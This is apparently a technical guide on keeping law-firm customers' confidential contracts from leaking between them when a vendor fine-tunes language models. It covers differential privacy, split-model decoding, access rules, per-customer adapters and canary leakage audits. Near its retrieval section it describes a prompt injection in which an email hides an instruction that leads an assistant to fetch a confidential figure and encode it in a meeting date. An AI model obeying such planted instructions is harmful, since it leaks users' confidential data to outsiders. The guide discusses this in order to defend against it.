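| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lease | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Firm A's merger agreement | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A supply contract | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
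| Sum | | | (0.3, 1.2) |

The merger agreement has the longest gradient because the model predicted its unusual terms poorly, and clipping cuts its influence to a fifth. If σ is 1 and the random noise is (0.8, −0.5), the noisy sum is (1.1, 0.7). Removing the agreement would move the sum by a distance of 1, about the size of the noise, so someone who saw only the noisy sum could not be confident that the agreement was included.

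*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives the settings for a one-billion-parameter model trained with DP from the start. Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.61 and an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. Given the size of the dataset, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being used in any step. The noise was small compared with the sum of so many gradients. Few vendors have enough customers to match those numbers when protecting customers instead of sequences.

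### Why a limit per record fails a customer with many records

Suppose a vendor trains with ε = 1 per record, and firm A supplied 100 records. Removing each record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, so removing all 100 can change it by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰. The guarantee for the firm is therefore only ε = 100, which would allow an observer to go from near-total ignorance to near-certainty.

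This is the group privacy rule. In full, a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ) for one record satisfies the following for k records:

(kε, δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1))

The allowance, δ, also grows. With ε = 1 and k = 100, a δ of one in ten billion becomes about 10³³. Since no probability exceeds 1, the rule then gives firm A no protection.

These are worst cases, in which all the records push the model in the same direction. Twenty drafts of one merger agreement do this wherever they state the fee. With ε = 1 per draft, the odds can change by a factor of up to 485 million for all twenty together, so a vendor could truthfully advertise ε = 1 while its model quoted the fee.

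A record can also be smaller than a document. VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count as separate units, although the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. A merger agreement of 50,000 tokens would fill about 49 sequences, so the simple rule would give it ε = 98 even if it appeared only once.

A calculation specific to DP-SGD gives a lower total ε for a user than the general rule does. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) plots this total for groups of up to ten records, with δ held fixed. It grew almost in proportion to the number of records, whereas under the general rule it grew exponentially. Proportional growth still leaves a firm with 100 contracts far outside any useful limit, unless the vendor starts from a much smaller ε per record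 and accepts the extra noise.

### Twenty customers or twenty thousand

The vendor can instead make the whole customer the unit of protection. Chua and colleagues describe a version of DP-SGD that samples users rather than records. At each step, it averages the gradients from several of each sampled user's records, clips each average to a norm of at most C, and adds noise to the sum over users. If each user is a law firm, removing firm A changes the sum by at most C, whether the firm supplied 100 contracts or 100,000.

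The size of the noise depends on C and σ, not on the number of customers, so the noise is a bigger problem when there are fewer customers. When the program divides the noisy sum by N customers, the noise in each weight becomes σ × C / N. Relative to the average update, this is 1,000 times larger with 20 customers than with 20,000. The total noise also grows with the number of weights, because each weight gets its own noise. The last column below compares the length of the whole noise vector with that of the longest possible average update, for σ = 1 and the 42-million-parameter adapter discussed earlier.

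| Customers in each step | Noise in each weight, as a share of C | Noise compared with the longest average update |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 324 times as long |
| 40 | 2.5% | 162 times as long |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.5 times as long |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.3 times as long |

Noise points in random directions, so it partly cancels over many steps while the useful part of the updates accumulates. Training can therefore work with a ratio above 1, but a ratio in the hundreds leaves very little to accumulate. Ganesh and Charles (2025) confirm in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that protecting users takes significantly more noise than protecting examples, and that the problem worsens as the model grows.

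Having few customers also removes most of the benefit of random sampling. If an observer can't tell which units took part in a step, the step reveals less about each of them. Ignoring δ, a step that would cost ε on its own costs only

ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

when each unit takes part with probability q. For ε = 1 and VaultGemma's chance of 1 in 25,000, the cost falls to about 0.00007. If half the customers take part in each step, it is 0.62, and if all of them do, it stays at 1. A vendor with 20 customers could include only one per step on average, which would cut the cost to 0.08, but then the noise would fall on one customer's update instead of being shared among twenty.

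Federated training among companies usually falls at the bad end of this range. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the typical number of participants at no more than a hundred, and *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) notes that all of them generally take part in every round. The latter paper suggests that protection for whole organisations may be too stringent and proposes that each organisation set its own ε for its own records. Firm A could then choose a stricter limit than firm B, but the protected unit would still be a record, so the privacy loss from the twenty drafts would again add up.

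### What the protection costs in accuracy

Published measurements of how much differential privacy reduces model quality are hard to compare because the studies protect different units and measure different tasks. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with adapters and protected either every email from one Enron sender or every summary of one book. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

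In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Some of the articles covered AI products that did not exist during GPT-J's original training. The researchers then checked the accuracy of claims in articles the model generated.

| Source | Model and task | Privacy unit | ε | With DP | Without DP |
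|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-2 small, predicting emails | One sender | 1 | Perplexity 33.4 | 18.6 |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-2 small, predicting emails | One sender | 8 | Perplexity 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-2 small, predicting book summaries | One book | 1 | Perplexity 27.3 | 24.1 |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-2 small, predicting book summaries | One book | 8 | Perplexity 27.0 | 24.1 |
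| Ramesh and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, writing articles on AI | 512 tokens | 8 | 31.6% of claims correct | 37.7% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, writing articles on AI | 512 tokens | 16 | 33.8% of claims correct | 37.7% |
| *VaultGemma* | VaultGemma 1B against Gemma 3 1B, trivia questions | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 11.2% correct | 39.8% |
| *VaultGemma* | VaultGemma 1B against Gemma 3 1B, easy science questions | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 51.8% correct | 71.3% |

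The book summaries are the closest match for a vendor with few customers, since they cover only about 184 books, compared with some 18,000 email senders. Loosening the limit from ε = 0.5 to ε = 8 improved perplexity on the summaries only from 27.4 to 27.0. Such a small gain from such a large change in ε suggests that the model learned little from the books under DP. A vendor with forty law firms would have fewer than a quarter as many units.

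Charles and colleagues got more encouraging results with a model of 350 million parameters. One of their datasets contained news articles from 8,759 websites, and they treated each website as a user. Fine-tuning with user-level DP improved the model at every limit and computing budget in their main comparison. However, they calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many websites, so their results apply better to a vendor with tens of thousands of customers than to one with 8,759. They also shuffled the data instead of sampling it at random, which can give weaker privacy than the stated ε, and they warn against using that shortcut to report guarantees on sensitive data.

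The comparison for VaultGemma somewhat overstates how much DP reduces performance, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer design and training recipe. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. When researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, they detected no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every other Gemma model they compared had memorized some samples. Choosing VaultGemma as a base model does not extend this protection to a vendor's customers, because the guarantee covers Google's training data and not the contracts the vendor adds.

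Google appears not to have released a successor to VaultGemma. Google Research's list of posts, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, includes no announcement of one between late 2025 and October 2026. Google's later work has turned to fine-tuning on company data. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for that purpose.

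Ramesh and colleagues' results may matter most for a drafting assistant. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With ε = 16 most of that gain disappeared, and with ε = 8 the model did no better than before fine-tuning. DP had spread the private models' probability over more tokens, and they wrote false statements rather than omitting the facts they had failed to learn. Human reviewers found the same tendency. In the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of the ε = 16 model's.

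On many science topics, the private model had better perplexity but was less factually accurate. A vendor that checked only perplexity could therefore miss the problem and release an assistant that writes fluent clauses with invented terms.

A fact had to appear several times in the training data before a model trained with differential privacy learned it, and under stricter privacy limits even many more repetitions were not enough. This is the intended effect for firm A's fee. It is a drawback for a rare kind of clause that only a few firms use and all of them would have been willing to share.

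### Different leakage at the same ε

Models fine-tuned from the same base model on the same dataset, with the same ε, can still differ in how much of that data they repeat. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with DP on profiles of invented authors, varying the batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They adjusted the noise each time to reach the same ε and kept only models that had gained nearly as much from training as the best one. They then prompted each model for the genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, with protection applied per record, some versions of the seven-billion-parameter model named the right genre for more than 80 per cent of authors, while others revealed little.

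This is consistent with the mathematics. At ε = 8, the odds can change by up to a factor of almost 3,000, so very different models can satisfy the same limit. The researchers had also quadrupled the dataset by paraphrasing it, so information about one author appeared in several records, and the limit for that author was looser than ε = 8.

The variation grew with ε, the size of the model and the amount of data. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates tended to increase memorization. Since developers tune these settings for accuracy, they may choose the leakier version without knowing it. A vendor also can't test one model at ε = 8 and conclude that another at ε = 4 is safer, because the second may have been trained with settings that leak more.

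### Microsoft's objection and three replies

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft reject DP as a defence for company data. They argue that ε often has to be large for a model to stay useful, so some leakage remains. They also point out that standard DP protects single samples, while a company's sensitive information usually spans many related records. In their view, protecting the whole group would make the model so much less useful that the method would be "nonviable for real-world deployment".

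The noise calculation supports the forty law firms' argument. The replies to that argument depend on a different model, number of customers or standard of proof.

One reply is that a vendor starts with a model that already writes well from public training, so it has little left to learn in the noisy stage. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reports that RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, scored 87.8 per cent with DP and 90.2 per cent without it on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The privacy limit was ε = 6.7 for each training example. Larger models also kept more of their accuracy, even though they receive more noise in total. Ramesh and colleagues add that DP fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned earlier.

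But judging whether one sentence follows from another relies mostly on general knowledge of language, whereas a vendor pools contracts to teach the model things that public text does not contain. The articles on AI products show how poorly DP can preserve that kind of learning. The reply works for tone, format and common clauses, but much less well for specialised knowledge.

A larger customer base is a better solution. Atlassian's change of terms affected roughly 300,000 organisations, close to the 342,477 users in Charles and colleagues' larger dataset, where DP fine-tuning clearly improved the model. At that scale, a privacy limit for each whole customer is realistic, but the vendor would still have to cap how much data large customers contribute. Ganesh and Charles found that a cap at the median number of examples per user worked well for the version of DP-SGD that samples individual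 records, though this discards much of the data from the biggest contributors, whose documents the vendor may have wanted most.

The remaining reply accepts a large ε and relies on tests to show that the model leaks less than the limit allows. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, plant invented records in the training data and then attack the model to find traces of them. They suggest planting some records repeatedly to check secrets that a small group of records shares, as the twenty drafts do. They also recommend planting them in the training run that produces the final model, which avoids certifying one model based on tests of another with the same ε.

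Such a test is useful evidence, but it covers only the attacks that someone tried. Adapters seemed invulnerable to membership inference until Ran and colleagues tried fifteen attacks instead of one. An ε of 1 per customer limits every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented. With ε = 50 and a clean test, almost all of the assurance comes from the test, so the vendor can promise little about attacks that nobody has tried.

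### Limiting answers by comparison with a second model

DP-SGD protects firm A even against someone who holds the weights. Because most customers see only a model's answers, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* proposes protecting the answers instead, with noise that depends on how much the outputs of a group of models differ.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) describes a method that also works on the answers. It divides the training data into two parts with no records in common and fine-tunes a model on each. For every token, it combines the two models' predictions so that the result stays close to both. If a secret appears in only one part, the model trained on the other part is unlikely to predict it, which keeps its combined probability low.

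The simplest rule takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next token is a digit of an account number. The first model has memorized the number and gives the right digit 91 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. The second was not trained on the number and gives every digit 10 per cent. The lower values are 10 per cent for the right digit and 1 per cent for each of the others. Rescaling raises the right digit to 53 per cent, so the combined model still leaks it.

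The leak comes from the rescaling. By concentrating its probability on one digit, the first model lowered the probability of all the others, although it had learned nothing about them. The researchers therefore divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean before taking the lower value. In the example, this gives the right digit a probability of 15 per cent, close to the 10 per cent of a random guess.

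They add a second change, called smoothing. Each fine-tuned model keeps its own probabilities for only the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most important difference, and all other tokens return to their base-model values. This removes faint traces of rare words and figures. The table shows what an attacker recovered from Llama 2 7B after it was fine-tuned for 50 passes over a set of invented names and ten-digit ID numbers.

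| Method | Complete numbers recovered | Average digits recovered before an error |
|---|---|---|
| One unprotected model | 73% | 7.4 |
| Lower of the two probabilities | 15% | 2.4 |
| Lower value after dividing by the geometric mean | 6% | 1.9 |
| The same with smoothing | Under 0.1% | 0.43 |
| Unprotected model, numbers outside its training data | Practically none | 0.12 |

Protection was weaker for ordinary text. When an attacker asked for the next token of a mathematics abstract from the training data, the full method reduced the attacker's success rate from 84 to 46 per cent. The rate for unseen abstracts was 38 per cent.

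The method caused no measurable loss of accuracy compared with an unprotected model trained on only one of the two parts of the data. On held-back text, the combined model predicted 50 per cent of tokens correctly for mathematics abstracts and 72 per cent for code, against 47 and 67 per cent for the unprotected model. This comparison does not show how much accuracy a vendor would lose by giving up a single model trained on all the data. The vendor also has to run three models for each token, though it can run them in parallel.

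The mathematical guarantee differs from DP in that it limits what an attacker gains from one token after one prompt, and these gains can accumulate over a long passage or many queries. It also assumes that at least one of the two models has never seen the secret or anything equivalent to it.

### Whether customers could be the split

That assumption fails if the vendor divides contracts at random. With twenty drafts of firm A's agreement, the chance that all land in the same part is about 1 in 500,000, so both models would almost certainly learn the fee. Segal and colleagues suggest keeping similar records together. The vendor could do this for everything firm A holds by dividing the data by customer, training one model on twenty of the firms and the other on the remaining twenty.

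This should protect a secret that only one firm has. If another firm acted for the seller and its files are in the other part, both models could memorize the fee. The vendor would have to find firms that worked on the same deals and put their files in the same part. Some mistakes might be tolerable, since Segal and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar methods kept most of their protection when as much as a third of the data overlapped. But that result is an average, so it gives little assurance about a single clause that both models have memorized.

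The combined model's usefulness is harder to predict. The researchers expected little loss because both parts of their data came from the same source, so the two models mostly agreed. Law firms differ more. If every firm that handles hospital mergers is in the first part, the second model will suppress what the first learned about those mergers. A vendor with hundreds of customers could balance the two parts, but with only two customers, the combined model could provide little beyond what both customers already knew.

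Patterns would get weaker protection than figures. Suppose firm A is the only firm in one part, its sellers accept unlimited liability in 70 per cent of contracts, and the rate in the other part is 30 per cent. With two possible outcomes, either rule for combining the models gives 50 per cent. If firm B knew the other part's rate, it could work out firm A's rate from the combined one. Customer-level DP with a small ε would also limit this inference.

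A dishonest customer might also defeat the split. Firm B, whose data is in the other part, could submit contracts like firm A's with many different break fees, so that the second model assigned each fee a plausible probability. The second model would then no longer keep the probability of 3.65 low, and the higher probability from the first model might show in the answers. Segal and colleagues planted sequences of random words in the training data, but only to measure how much the models memorized. They tested neither decoys meant to defeat the split nor a split by customer, so a vendor would have to test both before relying on the method.

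The vendor would also have to keep both models on its own servers. The protection exists only in the step that combines their predictions, and anyone with the weights of the model trained on firm A's files could skip that step.

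## Keeping customers' data out of each other's models

Differential privacy and split models both let firm B query weights trained on firm A's contracts, but limit what firm B can learn about those contracts. Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to see every document in its training data.

Under this rule, what the model has memorized no longer matters. If firm B may already read every training document, a clause that the model repeats, paraphrases or infers from several of them reveals only what firm B was allowed to know. The vendor doesn't have to estimate an extraction rate or choose an ε, and cleverer prompts don't weaken the protection. The rule works only if the access lists are correct and the base model was trained on no confidential data.

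The rule forbids almost all fine-tuning on data pooled from different customers. Firm B has no right to open firm A's contracts, so it may not use a model trained on any of them. The forty firms could share a model trained only on documents that all of them may read, such as published merger agreements or the vendor's own templates. A customer's consent to training is not enough, because a firm that lets the vendor learn from its contracts has not agreed to let thirty-nine rivals read them.

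### Choosing documents and users together

Inside one company, the rule allows more choice because colleagues' permissions overlap. Training a model on every document might leave nobody permitted to use it, while a model for everyone could be trained only on documents the whole company may open. Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice as a graph problem, drawing a line between each document and each user who may open it. A permitted combination is a biclique, meaning a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has a line to every document.

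Suppose a company has three employees, A, B and C. A and B can access document 1, all three can access document 2, and only A can access document 3.

| Users of the model | Documents they may all read | User-document pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| A alone | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 3 |

The method selects the combination with the most pairs, so the company would train on documents 1 and 2 and give the model to A and B. C would have to use the base model.

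Finding the best combination of users and documents in a large company can take too much computation, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their program collects every document that everyone on the list may open, then adds anyone else who may open all those documents. It discards combinations with too few users or documents and keeps the one with the most user-document pairs. This shortcut can miss the best combination. If one document is open to A, B and C and another to A, B and D, the program finds only combinations with three pairs, although giving A and B a model trained on both documents would make four. Missing the best combination makes the model less useful, but it doesn't make it less safe, because every user in each combination the program considers may open every document in it.

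By the same count, the forty law firms could pool very little. If each firm has 1,000 private contracts and all forty share 20 templates, a model for everyone would have 800 pairs to train on, while a model for one firm would have 1,020, so the vendor would do better to train a separate model for each firm.

Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning. It promises in its *Copilot Tuning overview* that tuned agents respect the access lists of their training data. But those lists can change after training. Microsoft says in its FAQ that if someone changes or deletes the original data, the model stays the same unless an administrator adjusts its permissions. An employee who loses access to a document might therefore keep using a model trained on it. Bhatt and colleagues leave access lists that change or contain errors to future work. According to itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning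 and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, Microsoft is temporarily withdrawing the tuning option for several types of agent, but existing fine-tuned agents will keep working.

### One adapter per customer

The vendor can serve all forty firms under the access rule by training a separate adapter for each on a base model trained without any customer's data. The adapters need little storage. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a census of public adapters in which the median file size was 160 MiB, or about 170 megabytes, for base models with eight billion parameters. Forty such files would take up about 7 gigabytes, less than half the size of one copy of the base model.

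Running separate adapters costs somewhat more. The server can keep each adapter separate from the base weights, which adds a little arithmetic for every token, or merge it into a full copy of the weights, which takes much more memory. The server generally cannot reuse text cached under one adapter for a request that uses another, so the vendor loses the savings from shared caches, although sharing caches between customers was risky anyway.

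The greater loss is that each firm's adapter learns only from that firm's contracts. If firm B has handled just two hospital mergers, its adapter will be little help with a third.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of separation on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per site. A program chose an adapter for each page, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted the second half of the page from the first. With Llama 2, perplexity was 2.4 when the program could choose any adapter and 15.2 when access rules excluded the one trained on the page's own site. The gap does not measure leakage, because the second score came from an adapter trained on a different site, which may have predicted the page worse than the base model would. The design protects the data because an adapter cannot store records that were never in its training data.

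The vendor must check a customer's identity before any program chooses an adapter by subject. In Fleshman and colleagues' tests, the program chose the right site's adapter only 69 to 81 per cent of the time. Such errors are tolerable among one firm's own adapters, but a program choosing among all forty firms' adapters would often apply the wrong firm's. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes a small network that learns to recognise an organisation's secret key and selects the matching adapter. An ordinary lookup from a customer's login to its adapter is easier to verify because no part of it is learned.

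A lookup can still fail if two adapters share an identifier. According to the documentation for vLLM, widely used software for running language models, each adapter needs a globally unique ID, but the software does not enforce this. By default, it also skips loading an adapter that it identifies as already loaded. If a coding error gave two firms the same ID, firm B's request could therefore run with firm A's adapter. Only one of the 62 research systems that Kliukovkin reviewed had trust as a design goal, so a vendor should not assume that the designers of its serving software planned for rival customers.

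Separate adapters also do not protect against faults in the software they share, which can leak data without involving the weights. Versions of vLLM before 0.27.0 had a bug that could give one user part or all of another's result when the server processed their requests together, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026).

A vendor can also undo the separation by combining adapters. Averaging several firms' adapters would put information from all their records into one set of weights, and the result may perform poorly. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two adapters that seemed most relevant to each page, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 2.4 to 19.5.

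Compression can also combine customers' adapters, though less obviously. To save memory, some systems extract a part that many adapters have in common and store only the differences for each customer. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) points out that a shared part computed from private adapters may weaken isolation between customers, and that the vendor has to recompute it whenever a customer joins or leaves. The paper instead proposes training the shared part only on the vendor's public data, which keeps each customer's information in a separate small file.

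### Modules that a vendor can switch off

Sometimes a firm wants to share what a model learned from its data with some customers but not others. For example, Firm A might share it with law firms in its own international network. A separate module for each data owner makes this possible.

Many language models have several parallel blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a router that decides which of them process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner its own expert. The owner copies the public model's block, trains the copy on its own data while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and sends the vendor the trained copy and a short list of numbers that the router uses to decide when the expert is relevant. The vendor can then combine experts from several owners without training on their data. It can later remove what an owner's data contributed by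 deleting that owner's expert and router numbers.

Shi and colleagues combined a public model with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, which raised the average score on 24 tasks from 36.9 to 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, and 51.5 with the same amount of data and twice the computation. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the average score by at most about four points, and some of that difference came from the extra computation.

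These experts are much larger than adapters, with roughly four billion parameters each, and each was trained on 50 billion tokens. A law firm with 1,000 contracts of 50,000 tokens each would have a thousandth as much text. *FlexMoRE* (2026) lets owners contribute small low-rank adapters instead, which would suit such a firm better.

Rival firms would gain little from either version. Firm B benefits from firm A's expert only while that expert is switched on, and firm B can then also try to extract firm A's records. To measure that risk, Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They recovered 0.7 per cent of the documents almost word for word from the combined model, 1.6 per cent from the mathematics model alone, and 0.1 per cent from a model that had never trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive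 data train their experts with differential privacy. Without it, the vendor would have to switch off firm A's expert for firm B. Firm B would then have only the public model and its own expert, much as if it had its own adapter.

The router numbers can also reveal something about an owner's data. They start as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that sharing them gives an attacker this average. This may overstate the exposure, because Shi and colleagues adjust the numbers during training. The risk is greater for an owner with few documents, because each document affects the average more.

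Some later designs are less strict about separation. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that keeping the shared layers fixed significantly reduced performance when they trained experts to work as assistants. So they let those layers change, averaged them across experts, and trained the router on a sample of data from every domain. Their model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 for full retraining. They were studying capability, not confidentiality. If a vendor copied their method, it could not remove firm A's influence by deleting firm A's expert, because the averaged layers and the router would still depend on firm A's data.

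*DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to models that process both images and text. Each client trains only on its own data and public data. The researchers call this data locality rather than a formal privacy guarantee. The method still averages some of the router's weights across clients, so a vendor would have to recompute that average when a client left.

### Retrieval in place of training

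The vendor can also leave contracts out of training and have the assistant retrieve them from firm B's own store when a lawyer there asks for a clause. The model then needs no training on any customer's data. If firm B deletes a contract from the store, later searches cannot find it, and the vendor does not have to retrain the model.

Retrieval makes prompts longer, which raises the cost of each answer. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning also teaches a model specialised knowledge more effectively, and they see retrieval as a complement to it. As with separate adapters, firm B gains nothing from the other thirty-nine firms' data, but it can see which of its past contracts a clause came from.

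The usual failure is a search that omits the customer filter and covers everyone's documents. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reports that Amazon advises vendors to use either filters or a separate search index for each customer. Separate indexes protect better against this mistake, because a search that doesn't specify an index should return nothing.

An access check needs to cover everyone who will read the answer, not only the person who asks. Suppose a lawyer at firm A asks the assistant to draft a reply to an email from firm B. Bhatt and colleagues describe how such an email could hide an instruction to look up a confidential figure and disguise it in the reply, for example by suggesting a meeting on 7 May to reveal revenue of $7 million. An ordinary access check would allow the lookup because the lawyer has permission to read the figure, and the lawyer might not notice anything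 odd about the date.

To prevent this, Bhatt and colleagues let the assistant use a retrieved document only if everyone in the exchange has access to it or the lawyer consents. The same rule applies to fine-tuned models. If the assistant used firm A's adapter to write the reply, firm B would receive text from weights trained on firm A's files, even though the vendor had loaded the right adapter. The assistant should use a model that both firms may use, usually the public base model.

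### Partial measures on pooled data

A vendor that still pools customers' data can clean the data before training or try to remove a customer's influence afterwards. Some of these measures only make leaks less likely, while others can support a promise to customers.

| Measure | Effect on the chance of leakage | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and numbers | Lowers it for the details removed | Only for text that a fixed rule removes completely |
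| Removing duplicate records | Lowers it for repeated text | None |
| Synthetic text from an ordinary model | May lower or raise it | None |
| Synthetic text from a model trained with differential privacy | Lowers it | Yes, for the chosen privacy unit |
| Unlearning a departed customer's data | Lowers it for direct questions | None |
| Retraining without that customer's data | Removes what came only from its records | Yes, unless other customers hold copies |

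Bhatt and colleagues accept that scrubbing (removing identifying details) and deduplication can make memorization less likely, but report no measurements of the effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on Chinese court documents, masking personal details barely changed what an attacker recovered, although many of the matches were probably guesses.

If the vendor deleted every digit from the contracts, the model would be guaranteed never to train on them. But contracts often state amounts in words as well, so "three and sixty-five hundredths per cent" would remain. Blank figures might be acceptable in a drafting assistant, since lawyers have to fill in the terms of their own deal anyway. The remaining text could still reveal an unusual arrangement, such as a fee that falls partway through a deal, and removing figures would not hide how often firm A's sellers accept unlimited liability.

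Deduplication should help most with records that appear many times, because repetition strongly increases memorization. To get the full benefit, the vendor would have to recognise twenty slightly different drafts as the same agreement and keep only one. Even that draft could leak, because a model can reproduce a detail it has seen only once. The fee may also appear in letters and memos that look nothing like the agreement.

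A vendor can replace real records with synthetic text, which a model writes to resemble them. If that model has seen firm A's contracts, it may copy the fee into the synthetic text. Akkus and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on generated data can increase both the extraction of personal details and the success of membership inference. The vendor would therefore need to test the synthetic text for leakage before training on it.

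A differentially private generator provides a guarantee that also covers any model trained on its text. But the vendor must choose a privacy unit, as in direct training, and forty customers are still too few to protect whole firms. Having each firm generate its own synthetic contracts would not help, because protecting the whole firm would then require text that barely depends on its contracts.

Firm A could instead review synthetic contracts and release them for the other firms to read. The vendor could then train a shared model on those contracts without breaking the access rule. The protection would depend on the review, since a lawyer checking hundreds of generated clauses might miss one that contains the real fee.

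Unlearning is meant for customers who leave, so it does not protect firm A while it remains a customer. It may not remove the firm's information afterwards either. Li and colleagues' attack recovered almost nothing after unlearning, but they cite studies in which information could still be recovered after unlearning appeared to have removed it, and one in which later fine-tuning reversed the unlearning. So even if the fee no longer appears in a vendor's tests, the vendor cannot promise firm A that it is gone from the weights.

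To keep that promise, the vendor would have to retrain without firm A's data, retire every copy of the old model, including any on customers' servers, and check whether another firm's files contain the same agreement. It could limit the cost by retraining on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, but firm A's contract should then state how long its data may remain in use after the firm leaves.

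## How to test a deployed model for leakage between customers

A vendor that trains on several customers' data can measure leakage by adding invented records, called canaries, to the training data and checking whether the model later outputs their contents. For example, the vendor might put a canary among firm A's contracts with a break fee that appears nowhere else. If the model outputs that fee in firm B's account, it has either leaked the canary or produced the fee by chance. To tell these apart, the vendor needs controls, which are invented records of the same kind that it keeps out of training.

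### The protocol

For firms A and B, the test has six steps:

1. The vendor invents 600 deals in firm A's usual format, each with a summary and a break-fee clause, and draws every fee and cutoff day at random. It picks 300 of the deals at random as canaries and holds back the other 300 as controls.
2. It files the canaries among firm A's contracts before any cleaning, so that they pass through the same removal of names and duplicates as real records. Some canaries appear once. Others appear 3, 10 or 30 times in different drafts and letters, to imitate a secret that recurs in firm A's files.
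3. It trains the model with the settings it will use for release.
4. Using firm B's account and the same product that firm B uses, a program asks for the clause in every canary and every control many times. The prompts range from an ordinary request for a clause in that industry to the opening words of the agreement.
5. The program counts how many secrets appear in the answers, including reworded ones, and compares the canaries with the controls.
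6. The vendor repeats the test for each release and each pair of customers.

Random selection in step 1 ensures that canaries and controls differ only by chance. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) also checked for such differences. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, held back 1,000 more, and found no significant difference between the groups in length or in the mix of addresses and numbers.

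Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the vendor plant canaries in the run that produces the final model, but the drafting assistant might then offer a customer one of the invented fees. The vendor could instead plant them in a separate run with identical settings, but two such runs can leak differently. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, the number of copies needed before secrets leaked varied between runs of the same model. A test of last year's release is even weaker evidence, because Hu and colleagues found large differences in leakage even between models with the same ε.

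A vendor with forty customer firms has 1,560 pairs to test, counting A-to-B and B-to-A separately. One training run can cover them all because it can include different canaries for every firm. If all the firms query the same weights, the vendor can test the weights from a few accounts and then check only that the remaining accounts reach the same model with the same filters. Each firm with its own adapter or customised copy needs a full test.

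The test has to cover the range of repetition found in the customers' data. When Noor and colleagues planted ten copies of each secret, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64.4 per cent of them and Gemma 3 1B almost none. With fifty copies, Gemma 3 1B leaked 61.7 per cent. A vendor that used Gemma and stopped at ten copies would have passed a model that leaks most of the secrets appearing fifty times. VaultGemma leaked 45.8 per cent at fifty copies, despite its differentially private initial training.

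Canaries measure how the model treats invented secrets. To check firm A's real secrets, the vendor can train another model without any of firm A's records and compare the two models' answers. In the federated experiment on Chinese court documents, a similar comparison with a base model showed that most of the apparent leakage was not real. The vendor should train each version at least twice to measure how much the answers vary between runs on the same data, since they will differ somewhat. A difference between the two versions that is no larger than this variation is not evidence of a leak.

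Leaving out each firm in turn would take at least forty extra training runs. Training eight models, each on a random half of the firms, takes fewer runs and leaves each firm out of about four models. The comparison is rougher because these models are trained on only half the data.

### Exposure and reconstruction lift

Exposure measures how highly the model ranks the true secret among all the values it could have had. The vendor computes the probability of every candidate in the same place in the text, sorts them, and applies this formula:

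exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

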